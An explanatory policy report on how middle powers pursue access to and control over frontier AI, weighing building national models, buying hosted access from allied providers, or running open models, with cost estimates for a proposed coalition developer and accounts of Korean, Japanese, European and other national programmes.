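# Access and control in national AI strategies: building, importing or using open models

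## What access to frontier AI and control over it mean

A national AI strategy is a government's plan for getting access to advanced AI and keeping some control over it. More than 60 countries have published one, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026). Frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, come from a handful of companies, all in the United States or China. A middle power, meaning a country with substantial economic and state capacity but no frontier developer, has to get these models from abroad or use weaker ones. Most advanced economies are in that position.

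Governments planning national AI strategies want both access to frontier AI and control over it. Access is the ability to use a model's capabilities, whoever owns or runs it. Control is the ability to decide whether, where and how a model runs, to inspect and change it, and to keep it running when others object. Governments want access so that their businesses, hospitals and cyber defence can use the best models. They want control so that no outsider can switch those models off, read what goes into them or shape what comes out. A ministry that subscribes to an American chatbot has plenty of access but almost no control, while a university that trained a small model on its own machines has complete control over it, though the model may not be very useful.

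"Sovereign AI" is the usual name for a policy of gaining more control over the AI a country depends on. The London think tank Chatham House defines it as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests, which is broad enough to cover almost any government AI policy. Control has several parts, and a country can have some without the others.

### The parts of control

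Continuity means that users can keep using a model. Under hosted access, customers use a model over the internet while its owner keeps the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Either the owner or its government can end the service. In June 2026, for example, a US order cut off foreign customers' access to two leading models. Keeping the computers in the country does not guarantee continuity and can even reduce it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, whose rules on keeping data inside the country limited the use of Amazon's cross-border backups and left services less resilient.

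Jurisdiction is about whose courts and police can demand the data. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American providers even when it sits on servers abroad, and American providers run most of the world's large clouds. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford survey of products sold under the sovereignty label, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) found these companies selling three grades of protection:

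- The American company owns and runs everything but adds software controls, such as encryption keys that the customer holds elsewhere. Microsoft and Amazon also promise European customers that they will fight any order to suspend service. As the Stanford researchers note, that promise concedes that such an order could come.
- A local firm runs the cloud on American technology. In France, S3NS, in which the defence group Thales holds a majority, does this with Google's.
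- The machines sit in a secure building with no link to the provider's global network, under cleared local staff. Defence and intelligence agencies are the main customers. Some analysts doubt that all of these systems are as isolated as the name "air-gapped" suggests.

Inspection means looking inside a model, and at what went into it, instead of only testing it from outside. Modification means changing it, such as by training it further on court records in the national language. Governments that join OpenAI for Countries, the American developer's programme for national partners, can have the company's models adapted to local needs, but they cannot inspect or retrain the underlying system themselves. An open model, whose weights anyone may download and run, allows any amount of modification but only partial inspection. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) warns governments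 that most "open-source" models are open only in their weights, and that their developers do not fully disclose the training data and process.

The ability to produce a successor is easy to overlook because it makes no difference when a government first chooses a model. A country can keep a model it has downloaded, but at recent rates of progress that model will look weak beside newer ones in two years. Without the people, data and compute (computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres) to train a replacement, the country has to wait for a foreign company to release one.

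### What a model rests on

Every model is part of a stack: chips, the data centres that house them, the energy that powers the data centres, training, the resulting weights, the hosting that lets people use the model, and applications. The United States leads in most of these layers, but the size of its lead varies widely.

At the bottom, the American company Nvidia supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Nvidia designs its chips but doesn't make them. TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build and memory that comes mostly from two South Korean firms and one American one. US export controls shut China's leading designer, Huawei, out of this supply chain, so it relies on a separate one. Epoch AI expects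 Huawei to produce about 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined power of 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a chip that first shipped in 2022. It expects Nvidia's output to equal 23 million H100s. Huawei's tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory. If it had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the total. The lower figure is based on ownership instead of location and leaves out smuggled chips, which may make up a third of China's compute. Five American companies together hold 71% of the total. As of January 2026, only 32 countries hosted AI data centres, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty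 in the Age of AI* (2026).

No country has comparable control over energy. China's installed solar capacity rose from 609 gigawatts in 2023 to 887 in 2024, while the United States has relied on fossil fuels to meet its growing demand. Gulf states have cheap fuel, and Canada and the Nordic countries have cold air, which lowers the cost of cooling data centers. Chatham House thinks middle powers may have the most leverage in energy.

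Training is the most concentrated layer. Poleg's chart, based on Epoch AI's model database, shows that the United States and China accounted for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models.

China does much better on weights, at least those that anyone can download. It holds nine of the top ten places for quality among open models, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Rohozinski reports in *Sovereignty by Download* that Kimi K2.6, from a Beijing start-up, briefly led one well-known ranking in April 2026. Microsoft, Google and Amazon control most hosting. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic take in from applications and paid model use. A middle power can do most for itself in applications, since a useful hospital tool needs local records and clinicians more than it needs a chip factory.

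*Visions of Sovereign AI*, by Brause and Mulani, rated 12 countries and blocs on six supply layers and classed the United States and China as "fully sovereign", its top rating. It rated South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as partly sovereign, and Singapore and Israel as largely dependent. Chatham House holds that full self-sufficiency is impossible even for the superpowers. That seems literally true, since a war over Taiwan would hurt both, though Epoch AI puts China's exposure to chip supply shocks at 2.7 times America's. The "fully sovereign" rating makes more sense as a judgement about leverage. The United States, for example, cannot build ASML's machines, but it and its allies have kept them out of China.

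### Three strategies and their mixtures

A middle power can get a model in three basic ways.

A country can build its own model, alone or with partners. CNAS counted 21 national projects training models from scratch as of June 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2024. None of them is at the frontier. A typical example is Switzerland's Apertus, which its makers intended to strengthen the country's digital sovereignty.

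A government can buy hosted access to frontier AI from a company in an allied country. Governments disclose these contracts less often than they announce national models, so published lists probably undercount the contracts.

A country can also adapt an open model. CNAS (2026) found that most national model projects that disclose their starting point are adapted versions of foreign open models, three-fifths of them American. Of the 25 model projects in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* that name a base model, 14 use Meta's Llama. Ukraine chose Google's Gemma on the reasoning, published in a Tony Blair Institute report, that sovereignty means "owning the adaptation layer".

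The table shows what each strategy gives in its pure form.

| | Build at home or with partners | Buy hosted access | Run an open model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Below the frontier so far | The best on sale | Behind the best closed models |
| Continuity | Yes, while chips and power last | Provider or its government can end it | Yes, while chips and power last |
| Jurisdiction over data | Home law, on home-owned machines | Provider's home state has a claim, except in the most isolated set-ups | Home law, on home-owned machines |
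| Inspection | Full, including training data | Outside testing only | Weights, but rarely training data |
| Modification | Full | What the provider offers | Full |
| Successor | Yes, if funding lasts | Provider decides | Depends on someone's next release |

Hardly any country uses one of these approaches in its pure form. Lu and colleagues describe several mixed arrangements. A government can license a company's finished model and do the last stage of training itself in a secure facility. It can also keep its documents in its own database and pass only the relevant ones to a purchased model that runs in a controlled environment. France and Germany have a partnership with the French developer Mistral and the German software firm SAP, under which the whole system stays in European data centres and is overseen by a board of European nationals. Governments also use commercial models for routine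 work and systems they control more tightly for sensitive work.

### A cyber-defence agency's choice

A national cyber-defence agency might want a model to search its government's software for flaws before attackers find them. The US cyber agency has reportedly been doing this with Anthropic's Mythos model (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*). Mythos also found vulnerabilities in classified systems during a government test, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*.

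Suppose the agency belongs to a middle power and buys hosted access to a model of that class. Within weeks it can use the best model on the market for finding flaws, with few staff and no data centre. But it has to send the source code of its tax system to a foreign company's servers, which also hold the list of flaws the model finds, at least for a while. An isolated installation would solve that problem if the provider were willing to put its best model in one. The risk of losing access is harder to remove. Parts of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence agency, lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). A foreign agency has no obvious reason to expect better treatment.

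If the agency runs an open model on its own servers, no code leaves the agency and nobody can withdraw the service. Engineers can train the model further on the agency's old vulnerability reports. They can also remove its refusals to write attack code, which defenders sometimes need to prove that a flaw is real. But an attacker with a better model may find flaws that the agency's scan missed, so the risk depends heavily on how far open models lag behind the frontier.

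Building a model gives the agency everything in the table's first column except the ability it wanted, which is to find flaws well. The project would take years, run on imported chips and probably produce a model that is worse at finding flaws than the open one the agency could download for free. It would make sense only if the country also wanted the model for many other purposes, or expected to lose access to both imported and open models.

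A sensible agency would probably use the hosted model on code that is already public or not very secret, keep an open model for classified systems, and employ enough engineers to switch suppliers quickly. This is a decent compromise, but it leaves the most secret code with the weaker scanner.

### Four ways to deal with the superpowers

Chatham House groups the options into four paths according to a country's relations with other states, not where the model comes from.

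A country specialises by becoming indispensable at one point in the supply chain, as the Netherlands has with ASML, and using that position to bargain. Chatham House advises governments to concentrate on one or two niches, gain the power to block foreign takeovers, and trade their speciality for guaranteed long-term access to models. It cites DeepMind, the British AI company that Google bought in 2014 for around $500 million, as a warning.

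Aligning means committing to one superpower's technology in return for preferential treatment. The UAE did this from a strong position, using its capital and energy to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre programme. An aligned country is exposed if the superpower's priorities change, so it is advised to get the terms in writing, including the conditions for suspension, and to keep enough experts at home to evaluate the technology it receives.

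Sharing means pooling money and bargaining power with other middle powers. The EU has taken this approach furthest, and supporters hope to follow the model of Airbus. EU members still rely overwhelmingly on American cloud providers.

Hedging means combining several foreign suppliers with a few national strengths, as Japan and Singapore do. Open models make this cheaper, but integrating the parts still takes real technical skill. The United States, China and Europe may also all distrust a country that buys from each of them.

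These paths do not match the three strategies one-to-one. The UAE, for example, aligns with the United States and also trains its own Falcon models. Specialising gives a country bargaining power but no model, and that power may not last. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a June 2026 workshop, a country may be able to use such leverage only once before its customers find other suppliers. ASML is probably an exception, since Epoch AI does not expect China to have comparable machines before 2030.

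### Sovereignty as managed dependence

Researchers who study what governments do under the sovereignty label keep finding that countries mostly want room to choose and that few believe in self-sufficiency. The Stanford memo therefore suggests "AI agency" as a better name, while CSET calls this "partial sovereignty". The Tony Blair Institute goes further, treating failure to use the best foreign systems as itself a threat to sovereignty.

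The most concrete evidence comes from the Stanford survey of products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI market to governments as a way to gain sovereignty. Meinhardt and colleagues concluded that these products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the companies. Nvidia has helped to set up what it calls AI factories, ready-made data centres with its own chips and software, in 25 countries. A country that later wanted to switch to another chipmaker would have to rewrite much of its code. OpenAI had 18 national partnerships as of June 2026, and it shelved its British data-centre project unilaterally. Buying from local firms reduces foreign dependence less than it might seem, since every local firm in the survey relied on foreign chips, clouds or models somewhere in its product.

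The survey relies on public announcements, and contracts between governments and AI companies are often secret, so some customers may have won better terms than it reports. The researchers' institute also takes money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, though that is unlikely to explain a finding so unflattering to the donors. The researchers also see real benefits in the products, which keep public records in the country and give some chips to local developers who used to have low priority for them. They favour open models as a remedy. These reduce dependence on the model's supplier, but a country that runs one at scale will usually still need foreign chips, and often a foreign cloud.

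## The case for building frontier models at home or with partners

The case for building rests on two claims. The first is that the best AI systems will decide which countries are economically and militarily strong, so a country that relies on weaker models will fall behind permanently. The second is that whoever owns the best systems can withhold them. If both are true, a country needs a frontier model that nobody else can switch off, and it has to build one because nobody sells them.

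Anton Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026) makes the most complete version of this argument. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote it within days of the US order of June 2026 that cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5. In his reading, Washington was worried about cybersecurity at home and used export controls because they were the quickest tool available, and foreign customers lost the model as a side effect. For allies, this is in one way worse than deliberate pressure, because a government can bargain with a country that wants something from it but has little to offer one that wasn't thinking about it.

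Leicht is more careful about the claim that the frontier decides national strength. In an interview with Tom Reed (2026), he granted that a lead of a few months may not matter much in research today, because a new material takes two years to get into production anyway. The lead starts to compound once AI speeds up the rest of the process. A company with the better model then designs and tests a product sooner and feeds the results back into the next design, while its rival is a few months behind on every round. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, made the same case to voters in September 2026, warning that the gap between countries with and without frontier AI could become far wider.

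People who accept this reasoning still disagree about what to build. Leicht thinks that only a full frontier developer would be enough, and that only a coalition could afford one. Others want each country to have a national laboratory whose models are weaker than the best American ones but always available.

### What a frontier developer would cost

Leicht estimates that the coalition project would cost about $500 billion over four years. He offers this as an order-of-magnitude guess and says his figures for chips and data centres might be off by a lot.

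| Item | Cost | What it pays for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion | About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, in fairly secure buildings |
| Political support | $80 billion | Energy subsidies, payments to regions that host data centres, money for people whom AI harms |
| Staff | $65 billion | About 3,150 people, plus the shares they give up by leaving American companies |
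| Rented compute | $25 billion | Computing until the project's own sites open |
| Existing AI firms | $25 billion | Roughly half of the coalition's AI sector |
| Grid and power plants | $10 billion | Connections and some new generation |
| Foreign AI agents | $3 billion | American coding agents for the first 18 months |
| Electricity | $3 billion | Running costs |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion, so the headline figure is a fair summary of the parts.

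Chips and the buildings that house them make up well over half of the cost. Leicht based the size of this item on the compute that one major American developer has already scheduled. His project would serve fewer customers than that developer but need more compute for research. The price comes to $92,000 to $100,000 per chip, including its share of the building and a premium for inexperience and for buying in a crowded market. If one Blackwell chip does the work of about two and a half H100s, 3 million Blackwells equal about a third of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Spread over four years, the order would be large but not impossible.

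The chips would draw 5–6 gigawatts, counting cooling and other overheads. The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 was xAI's Colossus 2, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers alone, according to Epoch AI. The project would therefore need about as much power as four or five sites of that size. Leicht would spread the chips across places with power to spare, such as Australia, Scandinavia and Iberia for renewables, France and Finland for nuclear, and old industrial zones in Germany. He points out that even Germany, which is not known for building quickly, put up gas terminals within ten months after the 2022 supply shock.

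The staff budget is high because the project can't offer shares in a company about to go public. Seven founders would get about $2.5 billion between them. Around 150 senior researchers would cost $10 billion, and 3,000 other technical staff $40 billion, or more than $3 million a year each. Another $10 billion would buy out the shares they forfeit. The figure for senior researchers is too high for the $5–8 million a year he suggests paying them, which comes to under $5 billion over four years, but the error is small relative to the total. The $3 billion for electricity also looks low, since at $60 a megawatt-hour it would run the finished sites for about a year.

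Leicht wants most of these people to come from American frontier developers, partly because researchers who change employers bring unpublished techniques with them. This is how the American companies keep up with each other. He expects hiring to transfer less of this knowledge as companies limit which secrets each employee knows and give more of the work to AI agents. He also told Reed that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost.

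The $500 billion would pay for reaching the frontier once, and the largest omission is the cost of staying there after the four years. Leicht estimates that a frontier model stays at the frontier for about three months. American companies pay for the next model with sales to millions of customers, but the project would start with almost no customers. He expects governments to subsidise the project for some time and perhaps to push their own industries into using its models, which would hurt those industries if the models were worse than the American ones.

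### Who would join and how it would hold together

No middle power could pay for this or withstand American pressure alone. Leicht would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia. He would give Britain, Japan and South Korea an open invitation, but doubts they would accept, because they depend on the United States for their security. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access without getting a vote.

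The obvious way for Washington to break up such a group is to offer one member a better deal. Britain, for example, might find it hard to refuse large data-centre investments and an exemption from export controls. Leicht proposes that members hand over most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start, on terms that stop them taking any of it back, so that a government that left would lose its stake.

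The organisation would look like an American AI company, because that is the only kind of organisation that has built a frontier model. A small group of founders, chosen for their research judgement, would run it from offices in several cities. Governments would carry the early risk and own the result, as European governments did with Airbus. Each government would appoint a "project czar" of ministerial rank, whose staff would represent it in the project and keep other officials out of the technical work. The project would buy firms such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere for their people and data but would not keep them intact. Leicht thinks the best researchers believe these firms have already failed.

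He then has to explain why the United States would sell 3 million chips to a project meant to escape its control. His answer is a "coercion shield". If Washington blocks the chips, the coalition would withhold things that American AI needs, above all ASML's lithography machines, and memory chips if South Korea joins. He is also counting on Nvidia to lobby for the sales to continue, since it needs ASML's machines to get its chips made, likes having many customers and has influence in the White House.

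This is the weakest part of the plan. The three most likely members include the Netherlands, and therefore ASML, but not South Korea and its memory makers, so the coalition has only one strong source of leverage. The United States can also retaliate outside AI, through tariffs or by withholding intelligence from Europe during the war in Ukraine, and Leicht told Reed that no clever AI policy solves that problem. The shield also depends on Americans not taking the project seriously. Leicht expects them to tolerate a rival they think will fail, so the protection weakens as the project begins to work.

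Leicht writes of the project that "in the real world, none of this will happen," and he told Reed that probably no treasury would agree to pay its share. He thinks the G7 countries other than the United States, together with Australia and South Korea, could afford it, but their finance ministers would have to borrow the money for a speculative venture with no business plan. The venture would also risk American retaliation and opposition from voters who may like AI less each year, and it would add another frontier developer to a race that many safety researchers want to slow down. Leicht still prefers access deals with the United States, and presents the project as what a government would have to do if it wanted certainty.

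### A national laboratory as a fallback

A cheaper option is to build models below the frontier. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay on the policy blog Features and Targets, argues for this. Its author once worked in the British government taskforce that decided against funding a national "BritGPT".

The essay opens with South Korea's steel industry. In 1969 the World Bank concluded that the country should not make steel, because it had no iron ore and little demand at home, and the world's most efficient steelmaker was next door in Japan. On that advice, the US Export-Import Bank refused a loan to the planned steelworks, POSCO. South Korea built it anyway. By 1981 the World Bank was calling POSCO the most efficient steel producer in the world, and in 1986 POSCO was helping to modernise an American steel plant. This is an example of what economists call dynamic comparative advantage,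 the idea that what a country is good at depends partly on what it has chosen to invest in.

The comparison is a useful reply to the claim that middle powers can't build good models because they haven't yet, but it proves less than it seems to. Japanese steelmakers supplied much of POSCO's technology, and Japanese reparations supplied much of its early funding. Steelmaking was also a mature industry whose best practice changed slowly enough for a newcomer to catch up. In AI, the leaders have every reason to keep their methods secret, and the state of the art advances every few months. The comparison also rests on a single case, chosen because it succeeded.

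Under the proposal, each country would set up one state-backed laboratory, supported by domestic companies that don't want to rely entirely on American AI. It would bring together the talent and compute now scattered across small firms. The laboratories could cooperate informally and perhaps merge later. Getting access to the best American systems would remain the priority. The laboratories' models would not compete with those systems but would provide an "always-on fallback" for times when access is severely limited.

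The essay argues that a model built at home or with partners would also be useful when nothing has gone wrong. Local companies and security agencies could build specialised systems on it using data they would never send abroad. It would also improve the government's bargaining position, since an American supplier could not charge or threaten as much if the customer had a decent alternative. The essay favours this approach over relying on downloaded open models because developers may stop releasing them, the best ones are Chinese, and nobody can yet reliably rule out hidden backdoors in a model that someone else trained.

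### Whether a fast follower is worth having

Leicht thinks a government that funds a fast follower, a developer that stays a steady distance behind the frontier, has misunderstood its own problem. If the United States restricts access to its best models and national power depends on those models, a model some months behind won't help. If the United States keeps selling access, the government would do better to buy the best models and spend its money on putting them to use.

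He adds that following gets harder as access to frontier models narrows. Followers learn a lot from using the leading models, and some train on their outputs, a technique called distillation. If the best models are available only to the US government and a few favoured buyers, followers can't copy them and may not even know what they can do. Meanwhile, the leaders use those models to speed up their own research.

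Access to frontier models can be partial, though the dilemma assumes it is either open or shut. *Against Comparative Advantage* describes developers and governments varying who gets which model, how much of it and how fast. The June order is also an intermediate case. Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describe the ban on Fable 5 as temporary. A fallback that would be no help in a permanent lockout can still be useful to a country that loses the best model for a few weeks or gets a restricted version of it.

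But the country may already have a fallback, because it can download an open model for free. A national laboratory is worth funding only if its model is better than the open ones, or if users can trust it where they can't trust those. An open model would probably be enough for most hospitals and companies. Defence and intelligence agencies have a better reason to want a domestic model, particularly if the strongest open models are Chinese. This case is narrower than the one advocates of national models usually make, and it supports a small laboratory with a few demanding customers. Leicht concedes that fast followers weaken American leverage a little and allow unlimited training on private data. He would be happy to see private companies become fast followers with some encouragement from governments, but he opposes a large state project that aims only to be a fast follower.

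### What national programmes have produced

South Korea has made the most progress. Kan and colleagues describe a contest its government opened in June 2025 to build a national model, with a total budget of about $350 million. Fifteen groups of companies applied and the government chose five. About every six months, judges score the models on benchmarks, expert opinion and user tests, and the government gives the eliminated teams' subsidies to the remaining teams. For the first round, it rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100s for three of the teams and spent about $45 million on training data. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only one team accepted.

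The government was strict about foreign software. In the first round it disqualified the internet company Naver because parts of its model that process images and sound came from Alibaba's Qwen. Motif, a small start-up that took the vacant place, then produced the contest's strongest model by one measure. Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that the science ministry ranked Motif 3 tenth in the world on a widely used index, ahead of every other model from outside the United States and China. It scored 47, against 37, 35 and 31 for the three teams that went through, according to Lee's *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026). The judges still eliminated Motif, because experts and users together controlled 60 of the 100 judging points and it did worse on usability.

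Kan and colleagues think these results suggest that training a decent model from scratch may be cheaper than most people think. That supports the case for a fallback laboratory, since several teams built respectable models for less than American companies spend in a few days. It doesn't help anyone who wants to reach the frontier. The contest aimed for 95% of the performance of the leading models, and Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that officials acknowledged the arrival of Claude Mythos in the spring had changed the situation.

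The government responded by adding a second programme, due to start in March 2027. It will invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) in a company or group of companies, and private investors must match that sum. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam Hyun-woo, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won will go to 10,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips and 800 billion won to training data. The two winners of the contest may join the new programme or continue making models for particular industries. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that Bae defends keeping both programmes, arguing that factories and government offices often need a cheap, secure and specialised model more than they need the largest one.

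The new programme's goal remains unclear. President Lee Jae Myung told the National Assembly in November that the Korean model should reach world-leading performance (Stan, 2026, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*). The ministry's stated goal is to compete with the leading Chinese open models, which is much easier. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University, one of the academics Lee Gyu-lee interviewed, pointed out that the original contest was also meant to produce a frontier model, and that the frontier will have moved by next year. If private investors match the government's share, the new budget will be 20 times as large as the contest's, but under 2% of Leicht's figure.

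Japan has committed more money to a narrower goal. Noetra, a company controlled by SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda, will receive 387.3 billion yen this fiscal year and about 1 trillion yen ($6.1 billion) over five years, according to Asia Times. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026) notes that the later payments depend on progress. Noetra aims to build models that run robots and factories, not to compete with OpenAI. Japanese manufacturers hold data in this field that American AI companies lack. This plan is close to what *Against Comparative Advantage* recommends, and it avoids Leicht's dilemma because the model would be useful even if Japan kept its access to American models.

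Noetra has produced little so far. It plans a data centre with about 27,500 Rubin chips. NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) puts the start of construction in April 2027 and the opening in June 2028, when the chips will be about two years old. Until then, Noetra will use Japanese providers' existing machines. It intends to start with a reasoning model that handles Japanese well, add images, video and sound by fiscal 2028, and build models that understand physical space by fiscal 2030. The finished site will draw 140 megawatts, under 3% of what Leicht's project needs.

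Europe's strongest developer, Mistral, is a private company whose backers include ASML, which invested €1.3 billion in 2025. Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, in October 2026, and Leicht counts the company as a fast follower. Germany's Sovereign Open Source Foundation Model Initiative started with tens of millions of euros. The European Commission announced a much larger fund in February 2025, with €20 billion for "gigafactories" of around 100,000 advanced chips each. Leicht considers the gigafactories a good idea that the Commission has since watered down until it is no longer ambitious. Even at full size, five of them would hold about half a million chips, a sixth of the number in his plan.

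The United Arab Emirates trained a large model earlier than most countries. In 2023 its state-funded Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, then one of the strongest open models, which it had trained on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. In 2024 India approved about $1.25 billion over five years for its national AI programme. It also lent the start-up Sarvam 4,096 Nvidia chips to train a national model, and Sarvam presented one with 105 billion parameters in February 2026. Both countries now have people who know how to train large models, and that expertise will be useful even if the models fall out of use.

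### Builders still need American chips

All of these programmes run on Nvidia hardware, and one objection is that they replace dependence on American models with dependence on American chips. Japan is the clearest case. Nvidia will supply the processors, racks, networking and data centre design for Noetra's site, and will offer its own open models and software alongside Noetra's (NVIDIA, 2026). The consultancy IDC (2026) titled its analysis "A Sovereignty Built on Dependence". South Korea is counting on Nvidia for 260,000 chips, a figure the company reaffirmed in November, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea’s Bae Says Nvidia Reaffirmed 260,000-GPU Plan* (2026).

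Home-grown chips do not yet end dependence on foreign suppliers. The Korean start-up Rebellions designs its own AI processors, and in November it agreed with Nvidia and SK Telecom to use them in SK Telecom's data centres. The Korean chips will connect to Nvidia's through Nvidia's own linking technology, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia, SKT, Rebellions to jointly establish heterogeneous computing system for AI* (2026). The deal gives Rebellions a customer and some experience, but its chips will enter Korean data centres as components of an Nvidia system.

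Dependence on American chips counts heavily against Leicht's coalition but much less against a small national laboratory. Access to a hosted model can end overnight, but chips a country has already installed would keep working if the United States stopped selling new ones, and they should last for several years. A laboratory that lost its supply could keep running its models and even train modest new ones, which is most of what matters in a fallback. A frontier developer cut off from new chips would soon fall behind, because Nvidia releases a better generation about every year.

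Leicht sees some hope even for the coalition. Chips do no direct harm in the way a model that finds software flaws might, so Washington would have a reason to block them only if it believed the project would succeed. But he also told Reed that he finds it very unrealistic in the long term to expect an administration that shut off Fable 5 for fear of misuse to let Europeans buy the means to build their own.

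Relying on foreign coding agents may be a worse problem than relying on foreign chips. Leicht says these AI systems, which write and run code with little supervision, already do much of the work inside frontier developers. The best are American. A laboratory without them would work much more slowly than its rivals, and the gap would widen as American developers improved the versions they keep for themselves. A laboratory can't stockpile hosted agents as it can chips, and the company selling them can refuse a competitor without waiting for a government order. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for frontier AI development. Leicht suggests paying OpenAI a premium for a contract or offering to run American agents on the project's own machines, and doing either in the first year, before Washington decides that the project might work.

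## The case for relying on allied providers

People who want middle powers to build frontier AI argue that a country with weak AI will be a weak country. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* accepts this but reaches the opposite conclusion from his plan for a coalition. It argues that if the best models matter so much, a country should buy them from the companies that already make them and spend its own money on putting them to use.

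Leicht gives three reasons why a country needs access to frontier models, not just decent ones. Firms with inferior AI will lose business to rivals with better systems, much as trading firms already lose to competitors whose connections are microseconds faster. Tax offices, courts and regulators will face a flood of AI-written filings and appeals, and will need comparable tools to process them. Attackers will use stolen models or near-frontier open ones, putting defenders with weaker AI at a disadvantage. Leicht thinks these outcomes, though not certain, are likely enough that a responsible government shouldn't go without frontier access.

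Importing is also the only strategy that gives a country continuous access to the best model. An importer gets each new generation when it goes on sale and shares the cost of training it with customers worldwide. According to Leicht, the most ambitious middle-power projects promise to reach the computing capacity the United States had a year earlier. A Japanese manufacturer that buys access now will have used frontier models for a year and a half by the time Noetra's data centre opens.

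Leicht worries more about governments that half-succeed at building than about those that ignore AI. A government that has ignored AI can change course after a shock, but one that has put a few hundred million into a national champion will hear that things are going well and keep waiting until the money has run out and it is too late to change. It may also push its own offices to use the champion's product. Leicht's example is French civil servants, who he says start meetings struggling with a state-approved video tool, then switch to a phone call. This is an argument against protecting local models, but Leicht would still keep a fast follower as a fallback if that didn't come at the expense of imports.

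### Where the value of AI ends up

Importing makes economic sense only if a country can prosper by using AI that others own. In *The Race Worth Winning*, a paper for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that it can. Middle powers don't decide whether or how AI gets built, but they have working economies and civil services to adapt to it, and Leicht and Ball think they could lead in doing so. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a February 2026 press release from Wired-Gov, makes the same case for Britain and Canada with humbler examples, such as farm work, shipbuilding and personalised healthcare.

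The economic reasoning comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. A model needs factories, workers, expert knowledge, suppliers and trusted brands to produce anything of value. The makers of general-purpose technologies have often kept only a small share of the gains, and competition may push down AI companies' prices. Most of the factories, workers and brands are outside the United States, so if AI companies keep only a small share, much of the gain should go to people in other countries.

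The claim about where the factories and workers are is well supported, since the United States produces only about a quarter of the world's output. The claim that AI companies will keep a small share is less certain. It depends on several developers continuing to compete, and on human expertise staying scarce once AI is cheap. A hospital's doctors, for example, would lose much of their bargaining power if the model replaced them instead of helping them. Leicht and Ball also expect income to move from workers to owners of capital, and from the countries that use AI to the countries that build it. Forethought hopes its argument will hold, but by default it expects the United States to dominate, producing perhaps 99% of world output.

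The argument looks sound for as long as AI needs people and machinery around it. A national laboratory below the frontier wouldn't escape the problem anyway, because it wouldn't earn a frontier developer's profits. Only something like Anton Leicht's coalition, in which middle powers would build frontier models together, could do that, and he seems to have become more sympathetic to the idea. The interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* introduces him as a supporter of it, and he says there that most countries without their own frontier models will by default get the risks of AI and few of the benefits.

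### What an assured-access deal contains

Most countries already import AI through subscriptions and pay-per-use connections. Leicht thinks these are too flimsy for a national supply, because young companies set the terms and keep changing their prices and products. Assured access means an agreement, usually backed by governments, that is meant to guarantee a country continued use of foreign frontier models. OpenAI's country partnerships are an early version, but Leicht finds most of them too narrow to supply a whole economy. A fuller deal would go roughly like this:

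1. The government and the developer agree which models the state gets and on what terms. Forethought thinks buyers should insist on the prices that American companies pay, and on comparable access for their armed forces. The agreement also sets conditions for private contracts, so that a small manufacturer doesn't have to negotiate alone.
2. The country offers land, power and money for data centres, and the developer guarantees it access in return. The developer gets computing power and, in Forethought's view, a stronger position against its own government.
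3. A long contract fixes volumes, prices and the right to new versions. It also leaves the buyer free to run other companies' models in the same data centres.
4. Defence and intelligence work runs on high-security machines inside the country.
5. The buyer may take a stake in the developer.
6. The buyer promises to guard the machines, check who uses them and keep out customers whom the exporting government bars. The developer keeps its safeguards against misuse in place.
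7. Both sides write down when either may suspend the deal.

How much of this a country needs depends on which risks it wants to guard against. Leicht distinguishes three, and thinks governments often pay for protection against the wrong one.

| What the exporter might do | Leicht's comparison | What protects the buyer | What the buyer still risks |
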